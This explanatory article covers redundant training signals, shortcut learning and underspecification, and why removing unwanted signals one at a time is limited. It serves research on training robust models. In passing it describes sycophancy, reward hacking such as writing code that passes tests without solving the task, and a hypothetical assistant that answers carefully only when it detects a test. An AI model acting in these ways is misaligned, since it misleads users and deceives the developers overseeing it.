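# How redundant training signals limit the exclusion of unwanted strategies in AI models

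## What does it mean for several signals to predict the same training target?

Developers train AI models such as chat assistants with an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model so that its outputs score better against a target, such as a correct label, a human rater's approval or a passed software test. Usually several features of a situation predict whether an output will meet the target, and a model can score well by relying on any of them. Developers want the model to rely on some of these features and not on others. The number of features, and how much they vary independently, affects whether developers can remove the unwanted ones from the model's decisions one at a time.

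Take an assistant that answers factual questions. A rater reads each answer and approves or rejects it, and approval is the reward. Suppose that the rater knows the subject well. The answers that win approval are then correct, and they also agree with what the rater already believed. They tend to sound confident, because the rater asks questions that have clear answers. And approval only ever arrives in sessions that look like tests, since nobody rates the assistant anywhere else. Correctness, agreement, a confident tone and signs of a test all predict approval. At least four ways of answering earn the same reward in training, and they part ways when the four features stop going together:

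| How the assistant answers | In training | The user holds a false belief | The evidence is thin | Nothing suggests a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the answer that the evidence supports | Approval | Corrects the user | Admits doubt | Still answers correctly |
| Agrees with the person asking | Approval | Repeats the false belief | Backs the user's guess | Agrees, right or wrong |
| Gives whichever answer sounds most confident | Approval | Sounds sure, right or wrong | Asserts something anyway | Sounds sure, right or wrong |
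| Answers with care only if it sees signs of a test | Approval | Corrects the user, if this looks like a test | Admits doubt, if this looks like a test | Answers carelessly |

More training sessions of the same kind would not tell these assistants apart, because all four would win approval in every session.

### Targets, signals and strategies

The *training target* is whatever training pushes the model to predict or obtain, which here is approval. A *signal* is a feature of the input, the response or the situation that predicts the target. A *strategy* is a rule for choosing outputs that relies on one or more signals. The *intended strategy* is the one the developers hope the model will learn, which here is giving the correct answer. An *unwanted strategy* is one that also scores well in training but that the developers would reject. *Signal redundancy* means that several signals each predict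 the target.

Much of the research literature uses the terms "shortcuts" or "spurious correlations" instead. The survey *The Clever Hans Mirage* takes its title from an early twentieth-century German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's body language.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, built a very small case of the problem. They trained a three-layer neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars were also bigger, so they contained more white pixels. Shape, pixel count and location each solved the task, and new pictures made in the same way could not reveal which of them the network was using. Moving the objects did reveal it. Accuracy fell to chance,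 so the network had learned location, where a person would have gone by shape. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, a design that treats all positions in an image alike, could not have taken this shortcut. Which signal a model settles on therefore depends on the model as well as on the data. (Counting pixels would presumably have remained open to the convolutional network.)

### Many models with the same score

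This situation is usually called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that developers set aside for testing. One of the paper's examples is a simple epidemic model. Early in an epidemic, infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the speed of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so a fast-spreading disease of short duration fits them as well as a slower one that lasts longer. Two such fits matched the early data identically but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. Which fit the procedure returned depended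 on where its search started.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a failure in which the training data favour the wrong signal. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge to be cancerous. The marks reveal a diagnosis that the image alone may not, so the most accurate model on such data has to use them. In the rater example, agreeing with the rater and being correct win equal approval if the rater is never mistaken. But if the rater is sometimes mistaken, an assistant that agrees wins more approval than one that is correct, so training favours agreement.

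Some formal definitions cover only the case in which the rater makes mistakes. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. The spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but only during training. Agreement with a rater who is never wrong does not meet this definition, because it adds no information beyond correctness, although a model could still rely on it without losing any reward. Signal redundancy includes both cases, but a mistaken rater requires better ratings, while signals that predict the target equally well require examples in which they disagree.

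Statisticians had noticed long before that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories about them. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation. Breiman noted that many of these equations usually come within 1% of the lowest error but differ in which variables appear to matter. Breiman also trained one small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

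Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, reports that researchers can now list or represent all the good models for some simple model types, such as sparse decision trees. Rudin sees the effect as good news because, when many models do well, some of them are likely to be simple enough for people to understand. In AI training, a model that uses the intended strategy may well be among those that score best, but training on the score does not select for it over the others.

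Rudin also attributes the effect to noise in the outcomes and expects less of it where the input fully determines the label, as in image recognition. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because the stars and moons example has none and three rules still fit it perfectly, which shows that overlapping signals are enough to produce the effect. D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in image and language models as well as in noisier medical ones.

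The same multiplicity appears when a model acts over many steps. In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found agents that visited the same states and took the same actions while relying on different features. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* applies the same idea to motives. An AI might want reward for its own sake, seek influence to pursue an unrelated long-term goal, or have picked up a collection of habits such as flattering users and writing test answers directly into code. The best-adapted version of each would behave the same way in training. This argument is theoretical and doesn't establish which of these motives real training produces.

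### How language models get their targets

Developers of language models usually combine several kinds of training. In *supervised fine-tuning* the model learns to reproduce example responses. *Preference training* uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, together with a judgement of which is better. In *reinforcement learning* the model produces its own responses or actions, and training makes the ones that earn reward more likely. Since people cannot read every response, developers often train a *reward model* on preference judgements and let it do the scoring. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, give the standard formula. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂,

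P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training the reward model means choosing r so that the judgements in the data come out as probable as possible. Any signal that separates the preferred responses from the others will help to do that, whatever the raters' reasons were.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on such data can be about equally accurate and still differ on what makes a response good. For each of three tasks and three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models. They started from five versions that differed only in the random seed of their pretraining (the long first phase, on a large body of text) and fine-tuned each version five times. Accuracy on held-out data varied little among the 25. For the middle-sized models judging summaries,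 it averaged 69.3% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked the same 16 candidate responses, they put a different one first more than half the time, both for summaries and for assistant dialogues.

Three kinds of unwanted behaviour recur in work on language models. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy. *Reward hacking* is earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a coding model reads the automatic tests and writes code that passes them without solving the problem. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its belief, that it is being tested. It is harmless in itself, but it gives a model the signal it needs to behave well only when tested. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) treats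 sycophancy and reward hacking, along with shortcut learning, as forms of underspecification. A reward that depends only on the final result leaves a great deal unspecified. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), agents rewarded only for their final answers learned to choose tools based on irrelevant cues.

### Independent signals and copies

Counting signals is of little use without knowing how they relate to one another. Two signals s₁ and s₂ are *independent given the target* y if

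P(s₁, s₂ | y) = P(s₁ | y) · P(s₂ | y).

Two signals' errors are independent if, once we know whether the rater approved, learning that one signal was wrong doesn't help predict whether the other was too. Suppose each signal matches the target 70% of the time. A majority vote among three independent signals is right about 78% of the time, and among nine about 90%. A vote among nine copies of one signal is still right only 70% of the time, because the copies are all wrong in the same cases.

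Weak signals can therefore add up to a strong one. *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which were slightly correlated with being female in the United States. A single visit is weak evidence of gender, but a whole browsing history can predict it quite accurately. Combining signals can also cancel some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models, which reduced reward hacking, and reduced it more when the models came from different pretraining runs. But all five models shared some errors, so some reward hacking remained. For example, assistants trained on the combined score still overused formulaic answer formats.

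Signals that are copies of each other in the training data may differ in new data, where each can support its own strategy. D'Amour and colleagues studied linear models that predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur together so regularly that analysts keep only one from each cluster. The researchers built 1,000 predictors with different choices of variant, and all of them did about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on other participants, and a predictor's rank in the British group was only weakly correlated with its rank outside it (0.135).

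How closely two signals track each other affects whether one change to the training data can exclude strategies based on both. Word count and sentence count are nearly the same signal, so training pairs in which the shorter answer wins as often as the longer one will largely stop both from predicting the winner. Agreement with the rater and a confident tone can vary separately. Examples in which the assistant earns approval for correcting a rater's false belief break the link between agreement and approval, but may leave the link between confidence and approval unchanged.

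### Redundant encodings, and redundancy inside the model

Research on discrimination ran into a related problem early on. A lender that deletes race or sex from its data can still treat applicants unfairly. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) lists "redundant encoding" among the reasons and gives redlining as a well-known form. A bank that refuses to serve certain neighbourhoods can discriminate by race without recording it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) defines redundant encodings as ways of predicting protected attributes from other features. *Classification* explains that if a model used an attribute before it was deleted, retraining recovers the attribute from the remaining features and produces essentially the same classifier. The chapter allows an exception for small sets of features chosen to be roughly independent, but the text used to train a language model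 does not meet that condition.

A redundant signal predicts the training target, whereas a redundant encoding predicts an attribute that has been deleted from the data. Suppose the developers of the rater's assistant remove every stated opinion from the prompts. The wording of a question often reveals the opinion anyway, so the assistant can keep agreeing with it, which is the same strategy as before. If the assistant starts to rely on a confident tone instead, it is using a different signal and its strategy has changed.

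*Representational redundancy* occurs when a network stores one concept in several places at once. As a network processes an input, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called its *activations*. Researchers read concepts from these with a *probe*, a small classifier that they train to detect, say, whether a response agrees with the user. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) examines sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into separate features, and describes a concept such as colour splitting into several "shards" that each respond in their own context. In one standard type of autoencoder, 26.1% of the ten most dominant features belonged to a redundant pair.

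The two kinds of redundancy can look alike from outside, since in both cases an intervention appears to succeed but the model still earns its reward in an unwanted way. To tell them apart, developers can suppress the part of the network that a probe associates with agreement, and then vary only the user's opinion. If the answers still follow the opinion, the network also held the concept somewhere else. If they no longer follow it but now track confidence, another signal has taken over. Fel and colleagues caution that a reward model may detect that a response agrees with the user without preferring it for that reason, so finding a concept in the activations does not establish that the model's decisions rely on it.

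Developers can counter an unwanted strategy through the data, the reward or the model's internals, and *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes methods for each. In the data, they can drop or give less weight to preference pairs that the unwanted concept explains well, or name the concept in the training prompt so that the model has less to learn from it. They can change the reward by scoring each response for the concept and subtracting a multiple of that score. Inside the model, they can shift the activations along the concept's direction during training, which removes the incentive to strengthen it. All of these methods require someone to identify the concept first. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* proposes a change to the data that avoids this requirement. Developers add pairs of equally good responses and label the winner at random, which weakens the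 model's reliance on any feature that differs within the pairs, including features nobody has named.

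## What happens when unwanted signals are removed one at a time?

Suppose developers notice that their assistant agrees with users regardless of the facts. They add training examples in which agreement no longer predicts approval, and with enough of these the model stops relying on agreement. Its behavior then depends on which signals remain and how much weight it already gave them.

### Signals compete during training

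A model learns from its errors. In the standard loss for a choice between two options, each example contributes log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how strongly the model favours the right option. Each example pushes on the model's weights in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m). At the start of training, m is about 0 and this factor is 0.5. Once one signal has raised m to 5, the factor is 0.0067, about 75 times smaller. The push towards using any other signal that predicts the same answers is then also about 75 times weaker, even though that signal is as informative as before. Such a signal can stay dormant, meaning that the model could use it but gives it little or no weight, until the signal the model learned first is removed.

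*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slow down the learning of rarer ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it in a small experiment where a two-layer network had to separate two classes of points in a plane, and both coordinates were useful. When the researchers moved the classes slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one. It still did so with longer training, a different optimiser, or the usual forms of regularisation, which are penalties and random disturbances that keep a network from fitting its data too closely. The paper also proves, for a simplified network with two linked features, that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

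Which signal a model learns first depends partly on how easy it is to extract. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained image networks on coloured, textured shapes in which two of the three properties each predicted the label perfectly. When those two were colour and shape, AlexNet represented colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to recover from some of its layers than before training. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, matching how easily each property could be recovered from untrained networks. In a separate test with strings of ones and zeros, an easy signal sometimes suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better. Shah and colleagues reported a similar preference for simple features in the same year, which researchers usually call simplicity bias.

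Experiments from 2026 measured this competition in a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, using 37 features of text. The training passages tied two features together. In one contest, all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English, and the model had to sort the passages into two unnamed categories. Its answers on Spanish prose and English code showed that it had learned to sort by language. A single number for each feature, its *feature strength*, predicted most outcomes, much as chess ratings predict games. In pairs not used to calculate these numbers, the feature with the higher number won 92.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 96.5% of the time with probes.

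Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest features in these experiments. A classifier meant to detect sycophancy will therefore tend to learn another feature instead if that feature accompanies sycophancy in the training examples. Naming the intended feature in the prompt often corrected this for fine-tuned models but had little effect on probes. The experiments compared only two features at a time, so the ranking suggests but does not demonstrate the order in which signals might take over as others are removed.

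One response to this competition is to limit whichever signal dominates. *Gradient Starvation* describes a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. With this penalty, the network in the two-coordinate task used both coordinates. The penalty works without anyone identifying the dominant signal, but it also cannot distinguish an unwanted signal from the intended one. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, show that regularisation against shortcuts sometimes suppresses the causal features along with the spurious ones.

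### How many signals can remain

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, worked out what removing signals does in a simple linear model. Take a reward model that has to predict which of two answers a rater preferred. Each signal points to one of the answers, and it is right a fixed share of the time. Suppose that the intended signal, which answer the evidence supports, is right with probability p. If it points to answer A, and both answers were equally likely to win beforehand, the odds that the rater preferred A are p to 1 − p. When several signals are independent given the target, Bayes' rule multiplies their odds together, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each signal therefore adds or subtracts a fixed amount,

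s = log(p / (1 − p)),

which is its *salience*. A signal that is right half the time has a salience of 0. One that is right 70% of the time has a salience of 0.85, and one that is right 95% of the time has 2.94. Logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of the signals through the function σ that reward models use, learns exactly these contributions if it has unlimited data.

Developers *cover* an unwanted signal when they change the training examples so that it points to either answer at random. It is then right half the time, so its salience falls to zero and the fitted model ignores it. The other signals keep the weights they had. To decide a case, the model adds the salience of the signals that point to the right answer and subtracts the salience of those that point to the wrong one. The hardest case is the one in which the intended signal is right and every uncovered unwanted signal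 is wrong. The model gets that case right, along with every other case in which the intended signal is right, if and only if

salience of the intended signal > total salience of the uncovered unwanted signals.

Say that the intended signal is right 95% of the time and competes with ten independent unwanted signals (cues, for short), each of which is right 70% of the time:

| Cues left uncovered | Their total salience | Margin in the hardest case |
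|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.47 | −5.53 |
| 4 | 3.39 | −0.44 |
| 3 | 2.54 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.94 |

At most three of the ten cues can remain, so developers have to cover the other seven. The limit stays at three however many cues there are, so with 100 cues, developers would have to cover 97.

Ordinary test scores give little warning of the problem. A model that uses all ten cues agrees with the raters on 97.2% of pairs like those in training, compared with 95% if it used the evidence alone, because the cues often supply the right answer when the evidence misleads. If the cues later become uninformative, each right only half the time, the model's accuracy falls to about 80%. Developers who check only whether the model gets the hardest case right will also see no progress until the seventh removal, although every removal improves the margin by 0.85.

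The result is different if the ten cues are exact copies, always right or wrong together. They then carry the evidence of a single cue, and their weights add up to 0.85 however training divides the total among them. Alavi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes independent signals, but the same reasoning applies. As developers randomise the copies one at a time, those that remain still carry all the information, and their weights still add up to 0.85. The total falls to zero only when developers randomise the last copy.

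With these numbers the intended signal outweighs the copies throughout, so ten copies do less harm than ten independent cues. But if the copied cue were right 97% of the time, its salience would be 3.48, and the model would get the hardest case wrong until developers broke the tenth copy. (Where one edit changes all the copies together, as with word count and sentence count, a single round can be enough.)

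Redundancy helps when developers want the additional signals. Suppose the model also sees the verdict of a separate fact-checker, which is right 95% of the time and makes independent mistakes. The intended signals then add up to 5.89, and six cues can remain instead of three. A third signal of the same quality raises the total to 8.83, which is more than all ten cues together, so developers would not have to cover any of them. This guarantee applies when all the intended signals are right.

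The formula gives infinite salience to a signal that is never wrong in training, such as agreement with a rater who makes no mistakes, so Alavi treats error-free data separately. With such data, gradient descent approaches the dividing line that stays as far as possible from the training examples, and a signal's salience becomes the square of its size in the input. The additive rule is otherwise the same. Cues that are large in the input can therefore outweigh a small intended signal even when that signal is never wrong.

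### Three effects that look like substitution

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that removing one signal can increase reliance on another. In its dataset, UrbanCars, the task is to classify the car in each picture as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. Each picture also has an urban or country background and an extra object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both fail to match in only 0.25% of the images, about 20 out of 8,000. Li and colleagues found that many methods for reducing the effect of one cue made the other more damaging, and they named the pattern after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up.

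Li and colleagues also found a cue that nobody had planted. In ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, many training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When the researchers added a similar watermark to all the test images, the accuracy of the network ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and accuracy dropped by an average of 10.7 points across the models they tried. Their remedy, which varies several cues during training, requires a list of the cues to vary.

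Later work repeated the warning without explaining the mechanism. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids known shortcuts, so they would miss a switch to an unknown one. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) leaves measuring how coexisting shortcuts affect one another to future research. *MiMu* (2025) proposes a way to reduce reliance on several shortcuts at once but still describes their interaction as unknown.

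At least three effects can produce the pattern. In one of them, *loss of accidental support*, the model does not come to rely on anything more than before. One of Alavi's numerical examples shows how this works if we apply its numbers to the reward model. The evidence is right 80% of the time (a salience of 1.39), agreement with the user 95% (2.94), a confident tone 88% (1.99) and greater length 60% (0.41). The table gives the model's margin in two cases as developers cover more cues. A positive margin means the model picks the right answer.

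| Cues covered | Only the confident tone misleads | All three cues mislead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | −3.96 |
| Agreement | −0.20 | −1.01 |
| Agreement and confident tone | 1.79 | 0.98 |

At first, agreement happens to support the right answer and helps outweigh the misleading tone. Covering agreement removes this support, and the model gets the case wrong, although its weight on a confident tone has not changed. Someone who tested only for the effect of tone would conclude that the model had switched to relying on tone. In general, covering a cue turns a right decision into a wrong one exactly when the cue supported the right answer and the margin was no larger than the cue's salience.

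In the hardest case, every uncovered cue points to the wrong answer, so removing any of them raises the margin. Worst-case accuracy in Alavi's model therefore never falls as coverage increases, although accuracy on particular kinds of case can fall substantially.

In *transfer to a copy*, the weight moves from the randomised signal to its copy. If training had split a weight of 0.85 evenly between two copies, randomising one would roughly double the weight on the other. The model still uses the same information, and the margin in the hardest case doesn't change.

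The third effect is the *growth of a dormant signal*, one that always carried information of its own but that the model had learned to use very little. This cannot occur in logistic regression with unlimited data, where every independent signal has its full weight from the start. It can occur in a neural network, and Alavi observed it in one that could use four cues to tell cats from dogs. In one training run, randomising one of the cues, a pattern of faint stripes, changed the network's score by only 0.08, less than the largest change from harmless edits such as adding a little noise. After Alavi covered the other three cues and retrained the network, randomising the stripes changed the score by 2.97.

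Developers can separate these effects by changing one signal at a time, both before and after a removal, and measuring how much the model's score changes. If the score responds to the remaining signals as it did before, the model has only lost accidental support. If it responds more strongly to one of them, developers can check the training data to see whether that signal is a copy of the one they removed.

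Alavi's rerun of UrbanCars allows a rough check of this kind. An ordinary network was 10.1 points less accurate when only the object was misleading than on typical images, and 8.3 points less accurate when only the background was. Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to examples that an early version of the network got wrong, cut the background gap to 1.2 points but widened the object gap to 16.4. Yet swapping the object changed only 13.7% of this network's predictions, compared with 18.0% for the ordinary one. The wider object gap is therefore more likely to reflect lost support from the background than greater reliance on the object, although the gap varied considerably among the three runs. When both cues were misleading, Just Train Twice reduced the gap from 61.4 points to 16.5.

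### What the linear model assumes

Alavi's rule assumes that each signal takes one of two values, that the signals are independent given the target, and that the model adds them up. Real signals are often partly correlated, which puts them between the independent cues and the exact copies of the ten-cue example. Someone also has to know which signal is intended, since the training data alone cannot establish it.

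The rule also assumes that developers randomise a covered cue in every training example. If they edit only half of the examples, a cue that was right 90% of the time is still right 70% of the time overall, and it keeps a salience of about 0.85. In simulations that met all the assumptions, the rule's predictions differed from the fitted model's in only 0.39% of 7,680 comparisons, and the mismatches were all near ties. In those simulations, 98.4% of the declines the rule predicted for particular groups occurred. When Alavi edited only half of the examples, 35% of the predicted declines occurred.

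Finally, the theorems concern a model that classifies a fixed set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model's own outputs determine which examples it learns from, and a signal the model stops using may also stop appearing in the data. The theorems do not address this case or establish whether biases in real reward models replace one another.

### Tests on neural networks

To test how much of the rule carries over to neural networks, Alavi added four artificial cues to small photographs of cats and dogs: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and the faint stripes. Each cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. The network could classify only about 73% of the images from the animals themselves. By the formula, this gives the animals a salience of about 1, against 2.94 for each cue, so even one uncovered cue should outweigh them. Alavi trained five networks for each of the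 16 possible sets of covered cues and tested them on every combination of misleading cues.

Accuracy on the worst combination averaged 0.0% with no cue covered, 0.1% with one, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four. It fell by less than a point in two of the 32 possible steps, but the average margin in the worst combination rose in every step. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 99.2% to 73.0%, because the network could no longer use cues that did predict the label there. A developer who judged the removals by the ordinary test score would have concluded that each one made the network worse.

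Accuracy also fell as predicted when Alavi covered a cue that pointed to the right answer and a misleading one remained. The average drop on those combinations was 32.7 points. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. One prediction failed. Accuracy should have stayed the same on combinations where Alavi had already covered all the misleading cues, but it fell by 8.5 points on average, mostly when the last cue was covered. In these images the network could not reliably recognise the animal and had been getting the right answer from the last cue.

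The additive part of the theory held up better than the formula for salience. Alavi could predict accuracy on combinations of misleading cues almost perfectly from the effects of single cues (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the network's score responded about twice as strongly to the patch and the border as to the tint and the stripes, even though all four cues matched the label equally often. So a signal's reliability in the data does not determine how much weight a network gives it, which fits what Hermann and Lampinen found about signals that are easy to extract. Developers of a real model would have to measure each signal's salience rather than calculate it from the training data. The count of seven out of ten in the worked example depends on the assumption that reliability and salience go together.

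Alavi then doubled the number of cues to eight and covered four of them. Before those four were covered, the network was 89.7% accurate on images in which only some of the other four cues were misleading, because the four that would later be covered still pointed to the right answer. Afterwards, its accuracy on the same kinds of image was 47.3%. Learning to ignore four cues had not taught the network to ignore cues in general.

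More natural pictures produced the same pattern on a smaller scale. Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto scenes of land or water and added a watermark to some of them. A network pretrained on ImageNet had to tell waterbirds from land birds. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of the training images and the watermark in 90%. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-case accuracy still rose in every case, from 66.5% with neither covered to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered and 98.2% with both covered.

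After Alavi covered the watermark in the bird experiment, the network's scores grew overall. Its response to the background rose from 4.4 to 5.0, and its response to the bird rose proportionally more, from 9.3 to 11.2. The background increase alone looks like substitution, but the network did not rely more on the background relative to the bird.

### Finding the next signal and knowing when to stop

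Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL. It edits one suspected cue at random, measures the average change in the model's score, and compares this with the change from edits that should not matter. In the linear model, this ranks the cues by salience. Removing the most salient cues first also takes the fewest steps to bring the remaining total below the intended signal, which is what a sufficient cover requires. In simulations, PEEL found the cues in order of salience in 94% to 98% of cases, and the exceptions were near ties.

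A search that stops when no single edit changes the model's answer can end too early. Suppose the intended signal contributes 1 to the score, two cues contribute 0.8 each, and all three always agree in the available data. The total is 2.6. Reversing either cue alone lowers it to 1.0, so the score stays positive, the answer doesn't change, and both cues look harmless. Reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which changes the answer even though the intended signal is the same.

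In the experiment with eight cues, randomising any single cue changed at most 1.3% of the network's answers, because the other seven still indicated the right answer. A test based on changed answers found none of the cues in three of five runs. The test based on scores found all eight in every run, and the retrained networks reached 71.2% in the worst case. Redundancy therefore makes one-at-a-time testing less sensitive, unless developers can see the model's scores as well as its answers. They also need to repeat the tests after each round of training, because a dormant signal such as the faint stripes can go undetected in the first test and matter later.

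Every removal also carries a risk of its own. Developers often edit examples automatically, and an edit can change more than it should. A rewrite meant to take the flattery out of a good answer might also introduce a factual error, while the data still record that answer as the better one. A model that learns from such faulty edits gives less weight to the intended signal. If p is the reliability of the intended signal and R is the total salience of the uncovered cues, the linear model gets the hardest case right only while the share of faulty edits is below

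δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

In the ten-cue example, this limit is 2.6% with three cues left, 12% with two, 28% with one and 50% with none. So developers who stop at the seventh removal, as soon as the rule permits, can tolerate very few faulty edits. If the training data are otherwise free of errors, the limit can fall to zero. In one simulation, a single faulty edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-case accuracy to zero after 873 training steps, though regularisation restored some tolerance.

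The experiment on bird photographs confirms that partial coverage is fragile. When only the background was covered, a 5% share of faulty edits cut worst-case accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, compared with a drop from 98.2% to 96.8% when both cues were covered. Before the experiment, Alavi had predicted that the partly covered network would tolerate up to 10% faulty edits, which was too high. Waterbirds made up only 21% of the images, and a later correction for this imbalance lowers the predicted limit to 3%. Checking a sample of 50 edits of each type was enough to detect and discard the faulty type, which raised the procedure's worst-case accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2%.

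Alavi could edit these pictures exactly, because they consisted of separate layers. When image-generating models made the edits instead, worst-case accuracy on the bird photographs reached 78.9%. These edits rarely damaged the bird, but across three datasets only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits made the intended change to the type of background. On a dataset of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the cue was gender, the procedure did slightly worse than no intervention, at 42.8% compared with 44.8%.

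With text, which is closer to the case of language models, the difficulty was finding the signals at all. Alavi trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Models are known to rely on shared words in this task, and the test set HANS contains sentence pairs in which relying on them gives the wrong answer. BERT scored 59.0% on HANS, where guessing would give 50%. An automated search for cues, starting from the model's mistakes, confirmed differences in style and complexity but never word overlap. Training on rewrites that varied the confirmed cues raised the score to 62.8%, while training on 12 general kinds of rewrite, with no search for cues, raised it to 64.7%.

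A different automated method in the same experiments added kinds of rewrites one at a time. The model's score on HANS first fell from 59.0% to 56.6%, then rose to 62.3% with six kinds. Developers who had evaluated the model after the first step might have abandoned the method before it improved the score.

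## How much varied data would it take to rule out all unwanted signals together?

Developers could try to break the links between all unwanted signals and the target at once, instead of removing the signals one at a time. They would then not have to discover each signal separately, but they would need training data in which every unwanted signal sometimes fails to match the target while the intended signal stays as reliable as before. How much data this takes depends on how the signals vary and on whether the model can combine them.

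Suppose a model could follow any of 1,000 unwanted cues, and developers collect ratings in separate batches, for example from different groups of raters. In each batch, a separate coin toss for each cue decides whether it favours the approved answers or the rejected ones. The intended signal favours the approved answers in every batch. The first batch rules out about half of the cues, because they favoured the rejected answers, and the second rules out about half of the rest. After ten batches about one cue is left, and after 17 the expected number is below 0.01. With a million cues, the same result takes 27 batches, because the number of batches needed grows with the logarithm of the number of cues.

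The number of batches stays this low only if the cues reverse often and independently. If each cue reversed in only 5% of batches, ruling out 1,000 cues would take 225 batches instead of 17. If every group of raters rewards a cue, as may happen with flattery, that cue will never be ruled out.

### Combinations of cues

A model can also add several cues together, and the sum may look stable even when each cue is unstable. Suppose that in one batch, approved answers score on average 1 point higher than rejected ones for confidence and 3 points higher for length, and that in another batch the gaps are 3 and 1. The gap for confidence plus length is 4 in both batches. If the cues are equally noisy in both, moving from one batch to the other won't push a model that uses the sum to adjust its weights. A third batch with gaps of 2 and 1 would show that the sum is unstable too, because its gap would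 be 3.

Researchers call such batches *environments*. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, searches for features for which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment. Unwanted features should fail this test because their relation to the target varies. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski worked out how many environments the method needs. They assume that developers know which environment each example comes from and have unlimited examples from each. They also assume that, given the label, all features follow normal distributions. The intended features have the same distribution in every environment, while the averages and spread of the unwanted ones differ. The model receives a linear mixture of these features.

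Under these assumptions, the best solution by IRM's criterion uses only the intended features if and only if there are more environments than dimensions of unwanted features. Each additional environment removes one dimension. With 1,000 unwanted dimensions and ten environments, a solution that passes the test can still use 991 of them, and it predicts the training labels better than the intended solution does. Ten batches were enough to nearly eliminate 1,000 separate cues, but they do very little to rule out weighted sums of those cues. If the unwanted features are predictive enough, a solution that uses only those features can also pass the test and predict the training labels better than the intended one.

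Non-linear models are a harder case than linear ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a non-linear predictor that matches the intended one on all but an exponentially small share of the training data. In an environment far enough from those in training, it behaves almost everywhere like a model trained in the ordinary way, and if the unwanted correlations reverse strongly enough there, it gets nearly every example wrong. This proves that such a predictor exists and that IRM barely penalises it, but not that training would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) also shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the stable features even in very simple problems, and that it is extremely sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

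In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) show that the number of environments needed can also grow logarithmically with the number of unwanted features when a model can combine features. They keep the assumptions of known environments, unlimited examples, normal distributions and a linear mixture. They also assume that the way the unwanted features vary together contains an independent random component in each environment, and that developers know how many dimensions the intended features have.

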